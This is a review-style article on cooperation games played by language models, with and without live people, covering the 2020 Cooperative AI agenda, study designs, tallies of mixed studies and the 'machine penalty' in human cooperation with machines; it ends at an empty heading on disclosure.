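# Human–AI and AI–AI cooperation in language-model experiments since 2023

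## What did the 2020 agenda say about cooperation between people and machines?

Research on cooperation studies how parties who could all gain by working together succeed or fail at it. Economists, psychologists and biologists have long studied this with simple games, in which two or more players choose moves and earn points or money based on everyone's choices. Since 2023, many researchers have also used language models as players. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one. In a model–model study, language models interact only with other language models. In a mixed study, at least one live person interacts with a model whose choices affect the result.

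The proposal to study people and machines together in this way predates the experiments. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that AI needed a field of research devoted to cooperation. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and his seven co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They wrote the agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT was released.

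Dafoe and colleagues define a problem of cooperation as one where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. An agent can be a person, a machine, a firm or a state. A footnote defines cooperation more strictly, as reaching an outcome that is Pareto-superior to another the agents might have reached, meaning that at least one of them is better off and none is worse off. If no worse outcome was possible, there was no opportunity to cooperate. Only effects on the participants count, so sellers whose pricing programs settle on a high price without communicating are cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues list such collusion among the field's possible harms.

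Players can cooperate whenever their interests overlap at least in part. Games range from those in which the players want exactly the same thing to those in which every gain for one is a loss for the other. Those in between are called mixed-motive games, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two players who each have two moves and rank the outcomes can face 144 distinct games, and they have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of them. However, a citation count in the agenda suggested that machine-learning researchers had favoured games of pure conflict.

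### Who cooperates with whom

Separate research communities had studied cooperation among people, among machines, and between people and machines. Dafoe and colleagues wanted these communities to talk to each other, but they did not expect cooperation to work the same way in all three settings. Even among humans, cooperation varies a good deal between children and adults, and between people in the eastern United States and people in Peruvian communities.

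The 2020 agenda predicted that machines would communicate with each other faster and more richly than people do, make strategic decisions more quickly and follow the principles of rational choice more closely. It also warned that learning algorithms often find solutions nobody intended, that machines learning to signal to each other may develop a code people cannot read, and that a machine may do well only with partners who play in a narrow range of ways. Some of this fits language models poorly. Two language models will usually exchange ordinary sentences, and whether they choose more rationally than people do needs to be measured.

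Dafoe and colleagues argued that a machine working in a mixed group of people and machines is more likely to succeed if its designers allow for human habits of thought, culture and personal expectations. They gave the example of self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but had struggled with assertive human drivers, even when those drivers only inched forward at an intersection. The mere presence of a machine can also change how the people in a group treat one another.

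A 2015 New York Times report, republished in The Irish Times as *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, describes a case of this kind. In a 2009 test, a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept creeping forward to gain an advantage. By 2015 engineers had changed the software so that the car inched forward too. The report doesn't cover how Google's cars fared with one another, so it supports only the human half of the comparison. A decade later Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, described a further step in the same direction. In a Wall Street Journal passage republished by Human Progress as *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, he explains that the company wanted "confidently assertive" cars because passive ones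 disrupted traffic.

The agenda also raised the question of whether a self-driving car would respond properly when a police officer waved it through an intersection. Engineers were still working on this in November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo filed a recall to improve its cars' response to manual commands after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Driving is very different from bargaining over money, but the case gives a reason to doubt that machines that cooperate well with each other will also cooperate well with people, and experiments can test this.

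### Two people, two machines

The first figure in the agenda begins with two people who have a problem to solve between them. Another panel shows one person with a machine assistant, such as a program that answers email as well as a human assistant would. A further panel combines these situations by showing two human–AI teams facing each other, each made up of one person and one AI system. Dafoe and colleagues expected advances in AI to let the centre of cooperation move "down" to the two machines. Their example is coordination between fully autonomous cars. The same shift would occur if two people who used to haggle let their software do it instead.

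The agenda's text on hybrid groups discusses a lone person facing a machine that serves somebody else, but none of the figure's six panels has this case as its main subject. Anyone who negotiates with a company's chatbot is in this position. It is also a likely intermediate stage before machines deal with each other, since one side will often hand over its decisions before the other does.

The downward arrow is a forecast of where cooperation will happen, not a guide to dividing research effort. The agenda covers cooperation among machines, among people, between people and machines, and in more complicated mixtures, without assigning a share of that effort to any of them. Dafoe and colleagues do want research on games of pure common interest to be complemented by work on mixed-motive games, where trust, deception and commitment become difficult. Researchers have since argued over how much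 of that work should involve live people.

### One principal or several

The agenda's most useful distinction for deciding which experiments count is between vertical and horizontal coordination. A principal is a person on whose behalf someone or something acts. Coordination is vertical when a machine ought to do what its one principal wants, and horizontal when there are several principals whose preferences all deserve weight. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make a system's aims match what people intend, addresses the vertical problem, as does much research on human–machine interaction. Dafoe and colleagues treat horizontal coordination as the core of their own field. They take the agents' basic preferences as given and ask how agents who want different things can all benefit.

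This excludes most studies of assistants. When a student asks a chatbot to improve an essay, only the student's wishes count, and the two have nothing to bargain over if the chatbot works as it should. A researcher can still ask whether the advice is good or whether the student relies on it too heavily. If the same chatbot negotiates with a stranger over the price of the student's old bicycle, the stranger is also a principal, which creates problems of bargaining, credible communication and trust. In the view of Dafoe and colleagues, research on assistants tends to neglect these problems.

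Players who want the same thing can still fail if each has to guess what the other will do, and the 2020 agenda lists games of pure common interest among its opportunities for cooperation. The subject therefore covers experiments in which a person and a model must match each other's moves, even though their interests never conflict, but not obedience to instructions.

A month before the agenda appeared, the Computing Community Consortium, which publishes papers on research priorities for American policymakers, issued its own statement, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020). The paper is mostly about people working with AI systems, and it expected many of these relationships to be asymmetric, "with the human ultimately in control". Much of it is vertical in the agenda's terms. For example, it asks what it means to cooperate with a person who eats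 a candy bar today while sincerely planning to go to the gym tomorrow, since a system that only observes behaviour would learn about the candy bar but not the plan. But it also asks what rules and markets would lead self-interested agents to good collective outcomes, and it warns that a machine able to predict people well enough to cooperate with them could also favour one party unfairly over another. It recommends a federally funded research programme covering both theory and experiments.

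In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors took the argument to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the comment warns that AI systems that engage poorly with humans will fail to deliver their benefits and may damage personal and social relationships. Dafoe and his co-authors also thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the piece in the Alignment Newsletter as a call to build systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action, instead of autonomous systems that researchers typically develop in settings without other agents.

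### The basic games

Most experiments on cooperation use a few standard games. In the tables below, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell. The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt come from Dafoe and colleagues.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
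|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player earns half a point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 0, whereas each would get 1 if both cooperated. If only one cooperates, the pair's total rises from 0 to 1, but the cooperator is worse off than if both had defected. An experiment that reports only total earnings can therefore show an improvement that would not count as cooperation under the agenda's stricter definition.

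Players who understand the game better are still tempted to defect. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would remove the temptation, and repetition can help as well. Suppose the game continues for another round with probability δ, and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Steady cooperation earns 1 per round, or an expected total of 1/(1 − δ), while steady defection earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation does at least as well as steady defection when δ is one third or more, and the same threshold applies when comparing it with alternating between the two moves. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation can break down. Neither can be rewarded later for cooperating in the last round, so both defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so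 on back to the start.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The obstacle is mistrust rather than greed, since neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who goes for the stag. With these payoffs, hunting the stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more than 6/11 (about 55 per cent) likely to do the same. Talk can help here, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma played once. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, both do best by hunting the stag.

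In a pure coordination game, players don't even risk choosing the better option alone, because no option is better than another. Two drivers who meet on a road need to keep to the same side, but either side works.

| Pure coordination | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs don't favour left or right, and drivers who choose at random will match only half the time. To match reliably, they need a message or a convention, which is a shared expectation about what people do. This makes the game a good test of whether a person and a machine follow the same conventions.

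Three other games involve dividing or pooling money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the recipient decides how much to send back. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns the most by contributing nothing.

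### What a language-model agent is

A language-model agent is a language model that receives the rules and history of a task and chooses actions or messages. In a typical experiment, the researcher describes the rules and payoffs in text and prompts the model for a move. The model responds with a word such as "cooperate", or with an offer or a message to the other player. A separate program reads the move from the response, calculates the payoffs, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again. This text is usually the model's only memory of the game. The opponent may be another model, a live person, or a script that follows a fixed rule such as "always defect".

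Dafoe and colleagues wrote from the perspective of deep learning and reinforcement learning, and mostly had in mind programs that improve by playing a game many times for a numerical reward. A language-model agent usually plays without such practice. Its behavior depends on the human writing it learned from, its developer's later training and the researcher's instructions, so the wording of those instructions can matter alongside the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues also ranked finding common ground between humans and machines as perhaps the greatest challenge for communication. Language models have made this easier, since a person can now bargain with a machine in plain English.

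Language models have made it harder to say whose welfare is at stake. The agenda takes each agent's preferences as given, but the points a model earns in a laboratory game are of no use to it, and it prefers more of them only in the sense that its instructions tell it to. In many experiments, therefore, the model is a principal only by stipulation. When a person instead delegates a decision or negotiation to the model and receives the payoff, there is a real second principal with something to lose.

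## Do language-model studies mostly pit models against models?

Few experiments with language-model agents include live people, judging by the lists of studies that reviewers have published. The model may instead play against another model, a script, or a player who exists only in the prompt, in which case it makes a single choice. The researcher's choice among these greatly affects what an experiment can reveal about cooperation between people and machines.

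### Five designs

Experiments cost least when models play every role. *GLEE* (2024), short for Games in Language-based Economic Environments, is a software framework for two-player games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Its developers ran 13 language models through more than 80,000 games and recorded about 587,000 decisions. No model did best on any measure, and each model's performance depended strongly on which model it faced.

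Model–model studies suit questions about how AI agents will deal with each other in the future. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect people to deploy more AI assistants that act on their behalf. They worry that these assistants may each serve their own user competently but together produce a bad result for everyone. Researchers can test this without human subjects. But games between models don't show whether a person trusts the machine, resents it or tries to exploit it.

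A scripted opponent gives the researcher more control. Because it follows a fixed rule, the researcher can work out the best possible reply and check whether the model finds it. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Phelps and Russell had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a simple program. They prompted the model to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. Its play changed with the prompt, though not always as they expected. The selfish version still cooperated somewhat, and more than the competitive one did. A limitation of scripted opponents is that they respond to betrayal only as programmed and have no interests, so the two sides have no joint welfare to improve.

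Other researchers compare the model with a human benchmark. Brookins and DeBacker asked GPT-3.5 to pretend to be a human and make one choice in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Lu and colleagues, it cooperated 65.4 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent in a meta-analysis of experiments with people, although about 28 per cent of its responses contained no clear answer. This is good evidence that the model and the people behaved differently, but weak evidence about how they would play against each other. Multiplying the two rates gives mutual cooperation in about 24 per cent of games, but this assumes that people treat the machine exactly as they treat each other, and the people in the meta-analysis never faced a machine.

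An old benchmark may also differ from the new experiment in its wording, stakes or number of rounds. Parallel groups remove that problem, because people play people and models play models under the same rules. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, in which 120 people played three rounds in the set-up that the researchers had used for model agents. The followers in this game responded to what another player contributed and to how that contribution had come about. Both groups gave more weight to the contribution itself, but the models gave its size much more weight than people did, while people were more sensitive to the intent behind it. The design isolates a difference between people and models very well, but it doesn't test how they play with each other. A person who cares about intent might react quite differently to a machine that has none, or seems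 to have none.

Only mixed studies observe how people react to models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Barak and Costa-Gomes had the same people play a guessing game against other people and against language models. Each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. A player who expects the others to reason further ahead should therefore guess lower. People guessed significantly lower against models than against people. Games between models could not have shown this, because the result concerns what people believe about models.

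Mixed studies have weaknesses too. Researchers have to recruit and pay people, which limits the number of games, and a newer model may have replaced the one they tested by the time the results are published. If participants know that they are playing with a machine, a change in their behaviour may come from that knowledge or from the way the machine plays. To separate the two, researchers have to vary what participants are told about their partner independently of who the partner is.

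Many studies use more than one design. *GLEE*, for example, includes a second dataset collected through an interface that let people play against the models. Any count therefore needs a rule for studies that belong in several categories.

### The missing count

The 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues includes a precedent for such a tally. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems into games of common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict, then looked at which of these papers researchers in different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. They called the keyword method a rough proxy. Their discussion of who is cooperating (people,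 machines or organisations) contains no equivalent figures.

A search for a published count of language-model studies by type of opponent found none. Reviewers have sorted the literature in other ways:

- Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, divide it into work that uses games to evaluate models, work that uses game theory to improve them, and work on their effects on society.
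- Feng, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios*, organise it by type of game, by the parts of an agent and by method of evaluation.
- Lu and colleagues list 27 papers under four games, without a column for the opponent.
- Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, coded 28 simulations, but they wanted to know whether another programmer could rebuild each one from its description.

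### A tally of two tables

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo, an independent researcher in Singapore, argues that language models are poor substitutes for human subjects in strategic games. The paper's table of 15 supporting studies is the most useful one for a tally because it lists where each study's human results came from. A study counts as mixed if a live person played against a language model in any part of it, and a study that appears under several games counts once.

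| Source of the human results | Studies |
|---|---|
| Live people who faced a model | 2 |
| Earlier experiments, published averages or existing data | 11 |
| None | 2 |

The two mixed studies are the guessing game by Barak and Costa-Gomes and a set of repeated games by Akata and colleagues. The 11 studies in the middle row include one by Mei and colleagues, who used data from 88,595 people on an online platform called MobLab. None of those data show a person responding to a language model.

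A performance table by Feng and colleagues covers 17 games from eight papers, seven of which are not in Teo's table. It gives a human score for only four games. Three of those come from *GLEE*, a mixed study. The fourth is Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, in which people and the model each won 52 per cent of the time, but the table does not show whether they played together. The two tables together cover 22 studies, of which at least three are mixed. That is about one in seven, roughly the same share as in Teo's table alone.

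The one-in-seven figure comes from a tally of two tables and isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field. Teo was looking for comparisons with human subjects, so studies with no human data are surely much rarer in the table than in the literature. But the table may also undercount experiments with live people, because Teo worked largely from abstracts, which may omit small ones. It also leaves out mixed studies that other reviewers knew about. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues with over 1,100 participants, in which models prompted to be fair drew about as much cooperation from people in a prisoner's dilemma as other people did.

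Many of the 22 studies are not really about cooperation either. They cover auctions, poker and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. A tally restricted to social dilemmas, coordination and bargaining would include even fewer studies, so a single one would move the result by several percentage points.

In Teo's table, the typical study compares a model's choices with those of people who played one another, often years earlier. Studies therefore don't divide, as is commonly assumed, into those with human participants and those in which models play each other. Readers can easily mistake these comparisons for evidence about human–AI interaction, because they present human and model results side by side.

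### Misleading titles

A keyword count like the one from 2020 would give wrong results here, because the word "human" in a title is a poor guide to who played. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) mostly reports a tournament between language models and 240 scripted strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies come from a collection that began with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament of computer programs. Some games lasted 50 rounds, and others had a 0.95 probability of continuing after each round. Singh and colleagues ran every pairing 20 times and found that the models did at least as well as the best scripts, such as tit-for-tat.

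The title has some basis, since a side experiment included ten people. Each played against a script with a fixed strategy, a script that changed strategy partway through, and the model that had done best in the tournament. The people cooperated in about 69 per cent of their moves against the model. But no one played against another person, so the experiment cannot show whether people cooperated less because their opponent was a machine.

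The side experiment is also hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues describe the models in the abstract as "rivaling or surpassing human adaptability", but write in the introduction that they adapt more slowly than people do. The results table supports the abstract: after the script changed strategy, people needed 5.4 rounds to adjust and the model needed 3.7. Singh and colleagues also conclude that people cooperated more than the model after the change, yet their table shows cooperation rates of 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model. With only ten participants, neither difference is strong evidence.

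The word "mixed" can also mislead, because a mixed group may not include people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares model agents with people from an earlier network experiment, and finds that the agents can match the group's overall cooperation without matching how individuals behave. Its "mixed populations" combine model agents with agents that act at random. In other papers, a mixed group contains several different language models.

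### What models do with one another

Studies that pair models with other models can still be informative, and they provide some of the best evidence against generalising from their results.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested the theory of super-additive cooperation, which comes from research on human evolution. According to the theory, repeated interaction and rivalry between groups reliably sustain cooperation together, but not separately. Tonini and Galke put six copies of one small model into a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one version, there were no teams and every copy played every other. In another, two teams of three played only against their rivals. In the combined version, they played against both rivals and team-mates. The prompts called the moves "action a" and "action b" so that the word "cooperate" would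 not influence the choice. The researchers ran each version five times with each of three models.

| Share of cooperative moves | Repeated play only | Group rivalry only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| **Phi4** | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| **Cogito** | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models fit the theory. The third, Cogito, did not, and it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game. Tonini and Galke point out that the other two models' results resemble those of an experiment with people in Papua New Guinea.

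Differences in the prompt are a simpler explanation for much of the increase. The agents' instructions were to seek the highest personal score in the first version, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two team-mates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so team-mates who care about the group's total face no dilemma. Six of the 15 matches in the combined version are between team-mates, and Tonini and Galke report that these matches account for most of the rise. First moves against an unidentified opponent are a better test. Cooperation on those moves also rose compared with repeated play alone, from 29 to 43 per cent for Phi4 and from 27 to 39 per cent for Qwen3, but the margins of error overlap.

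*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 3,950 games with five commercial or openly available models. It uses the collective-risk dilemma, a game devised to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, they lose it with probability *p*.

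If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, or 40(1 − *p*) on average. Average earnings are the same in both cases when the risk, *p*, is one half. A group that cares only about average earnings should therefore reach the target when the risk is higher and contribute nothing when it is lower.

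The models often looked more cooperative than people, but their contributions hardly responded to the risk. When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which cost them money and protected nothing. In the original experiment with people, by contrast, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 per cent and none did at 10 per cent.

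At zero risk, the instructions affected contributions considerably. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, contributed an average of 20.9 units under the basic prompt and 18 under a more neutral one. When the researchers added that only its own final payoff mattered, its average contribution fell to 0.3. Results obtained without a stated goal may therefore not hold when a user states one.

Huynh and colleagues then placed each model with five scripted partners. The models made exactly the best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best reply was the equal share that they tended to contribute anyway. Success became less reliable when different models played in the same group. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, replaced one copy, the group succeeded in just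 11 of 30 games. Groups of models that tended to contribute more than necessary could still reach the target despite the same loss.

If replacing one model with another can undo a perfect record of cooperation, replacing it with a person could too. This is the strongest reason in these studies to doubt that cooperation among models will carry over to people. People's contributions also tend to decline over repeated rounds of public goods games, so a human player might well cause the same kind of last-minute failure. A study mixing people and models could test whether the other models would then compensate, and whether the person would contribute more after seeing them do so.

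A third example is *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), in which four small models played four repeated games under six different descriptions, with or without a one-sentence message before play. The models changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. The messages made play steadier but not necessarily more cooperative, since two players who defect in every round are also perfectly steady. The experiment does not show how a person would interpret such a message or whether they would believe it.

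All of these results may depend on details that readers rarely see. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ye and colleagues gave agents the same personal descriptions as prose, as a list or as a table. With one model, the format changed the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points, though with DeepSeek-V3 the difference was about one point. Downes and colleagues found a similar effect when they rebuilt a published coordination game in which 24 agents choose between two letters and earn points for matching. The original prompt asks the model to answer as an outside observer. When they addressed it as a player instead, the share of runs that settled on the letter agents individually favoured rose from 35 to 100 per cent. None of the 28 papers they reviewed fully specified how its main request to the model worked.

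People are also sensitive to framing, so this sensitivity is not a reason to dismiss the experiments. But a single cooperation rate for "language models" means little without the exact prompt and model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), itself a model–model study, treats such experiments as a way to probe mechanisms and generate hypotheses, "not as substitutes for historical inference or human-subject research". Much of this literature would be easier to use if more papers made that distinction.

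### Has the number of mixed studies risen since 2025?

In Teo's table, two of the four studies dated 2025 are mixed, compared with none of the 11 dated earlier. This apparent sharp rise depends partly on the study by Akata and colleagues, one of the two, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025. In 2024, Lu and colleagues described it as an experiment in which models played one another, so both its date and its design depend on which version a reviewer reads. The table also contains no studies dated 2026, although Teo gives its range as 2022 to 2026.

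Mixed studies have continued to appear. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) combines simulations with studies of real users, in situations where the two sides' aims only partly agree. Its stated reasons for including people are that direct non-cooperative dynamics between humans and AI remain "largely unexplored" and that researchers need to check simulated results against data from human subjects. This suggests that mixed studies were still scarce in April 2026.

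Isolated examples cannot establish a trend, however, and no yearly count of mixed studies appears to be available. Even if their number is growing, their share of the literature could be falling, because a team can run tens of thousands of games between models without recruiting any participants.

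## Do people cooperate less with a language model than with another person?

People who know they are playing a game with a machine usually cooperate somewhat less than they would with a person. Researchers call this difference the machine penalty. They first measured it with simple scripts and learning programs, before anyone used a language model as a player.

### The machine penalty before language models

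Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, built a learning program called S# for repeated two-player games. It switches between ready-made strategies, rarely abandons cooperation once both players have settled on it, and sends messages from a fixed list. In their final study, 66 volunteers played three games, including a prisoner's dilemma, with one another or with S#. Without messages, neither kind of pair cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair, and people cooperated with S# about as much as with one another. Two copies of S# did much better than two people, who more often broke off a cooperative pattern or broke their promises.

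However, the computer interface hid the partner's identity, and many participants could not tell S# from a person. The experiment shows that a machine can play well enough to win people's cooperation, but it does not measure how much less people cooperate when they know their partner is a machine.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of what a partner is from the effect of what people believe it is. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. According to Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, the bots were better than people at drawing out cooperation, but lost this advantage when participants learned what they were. Yasseri and colleagues also cite experiments by De Melo and colleagues (2016) and Karpus and colleagues (2021), who found people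 more willing to exploit machines and less inclined to feel guilty about it. Karpus and colleagues describe the AI as benevolent in their title, "Algorithm exploitation: Humans are keen to exploit benevolent AI". If that description is right, people were not exploiting the AI because it had behaved badly.

Another way to isolate people's attitudes is to use only human players and tell some of them that their partners are machines. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, where nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally within the group, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each token. Because no machines played, any difference in contributions must come from what players were told about their three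 partners.

The label reduced contributions in four of the five versions of the game.

| What players could do after each round | Drop in contributions when partners were supposedly machines (tokens, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also reward others, at a cost | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish others, at a cost | 1.0 to 4.2 |
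| Also reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only the two together closed the gap. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, while people who believed their partners were human kept their contributions steady. Makovi and colleagues tentatively suggest that people were testing what they could get away with when they thought their partners were machines, and that the possibility of punishment stopped this.

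In a side condition, the researchers told participants that only one or two of their partners were machines, and these participants contributed no less than people who believed their whole group was human. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how partners behave rather than on whether they are human or AI. People may therefore cooperate less mainly when they deal only with machines, as when negotiating with a company's chatbot.

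The difference also depends on the kind of decision. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in which people dealt with either a machine or an equally capable person. People were much less generous and helpful towards machines, with a gap of 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely responses vary) across nine studies. They also showed less moral concern, including guilt (0.38). But there was almost no gap in trusting behaviour (0.02), and the gap in strategic choices in economic games (0.09) was small enough to be due to chance.

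### Who gets the machine's money?

Giving money to another person makes someone better off, but whether giving money to a machine does so depends on where the money goes, and most researchers have not told their participants. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviews the instructions of 160 experiments with machine players. Of these, 132 gave no information about the machine's earnings, and only nine had the money go to a human being.

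An online experiment with 1,198 people then tested whether this matters. Participants chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one of which favoured the participant. The machine was a program trained to imitate human choices, not a language model.

| Who was on the other side, and who got the money | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| A person, who kept it | 29.9% |
| A machine; an uninvolved person got it | 24.3% |
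| A machine; its programmer got it | 23.5% |
| A machine; no information | 14.5% |
| A machine, which "earned" it | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody got it | 9.4% |

Generosity fell by about six percentage points when a machine was placed between giver and receiver, and by a further 10 to 15 points when there was no human receiver. An experiment that doesn't tell participants who gets the money may therefore mostly measure their reasonable reluctance to give money to nobody. Its result would be weak evidence of how people cooperate with a model that acts for a customer, an employer or a neighbour.

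### Five games with ChatGPT in a real person's place

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, avoided this problem. Their online experiment had 3,552 participants, of whom 2,905 played five games and 647 tried to tell the model's decisions from those of people. Every interaction was between two people, one of whom had support from ChatGPT. When ChatGPT made that person's decision, the person still received the payoff, so a participant who defected on the model still took money from someone, just as in a game without AI.

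The experiment had six treatments, built from three rules about who decides:

- **Random takeover.** ChatGPT decided for the supported participant half the time.
- **Open delegation.** The supported participant chose whether to let ChatGPT decide.
- **Hidden delegation.** The supported participant had the same choice, but the other participant could not know the outcome.

The other participant made two decisions under the first two rules, one for if a person was deciding and one for if ChatGPT was, but only one decision under hidden delegation. Each rule had a standard and a personalised version. In the personalised version, participants first answered seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT was to decide like someone who had given those answers.

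Participants made each of the seven decisions in these games twice, first as the person with ChatGPT's support and then as the person without it. They could not chat, and they did not learn how earlier games had gone. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the other player got 1. In the coordination game, each player named one of five planets, and both earned more if they named the same one.

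| Decision | When a person decided for the other side | When ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Trust game: sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: points returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Coordination game: named the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: points offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

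All seven differences are statistically significant, although the last is tiny. The gap in the prisoner's dilemma is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is compatible with the small effect on strategic choices that Zhou and colleagues could not rule out. The gap in sending money is about 0.26 standard deviations, clearly larger than expected from their result for trusting behaviour.

The penalty was not significantly smaller among the nearly half of participants who had used ChatGPT before. Personalisation did not reduce it either, perhaps because participants doubted that seven questions could capture what another person wanted. But part of the gap may come from the design, since asking participants for one decision about a person and another about ChatGPT, side by side, suggests to them that the two should differ.

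Although people cooperated less with ChatGPT, pairs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt earned more on average when it was involved, because it always cooperated. The gains were uneven, however. If a model always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and people cooperate with it 49 per cent of the time, the person it represents earns 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1, or about 2.96 points, while the opponent earns about 6.53. If two people each cooperate 56 per cent of the time, each can expect about 4.37. The model therefore raises the pair's average from 4.37 to about 4.75, but leaves the person it represents slightly worse off than if both sides had defected. This is not an improvement under the stricter definition in the 2020 agenda, which requires that nobody lose.

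Dvorak and colleagues tested only the ChatGPT version of 30 January 2023, and warn that their results may not carry over to repeated play, where people can learn how a model behaves. Their participants also could not talk to the model. Conversation may matter a great deal, since *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that, in games with communication, people cooperated with models that acted fairly about as much as with other people.

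### Does disclosure reduce cooperation?

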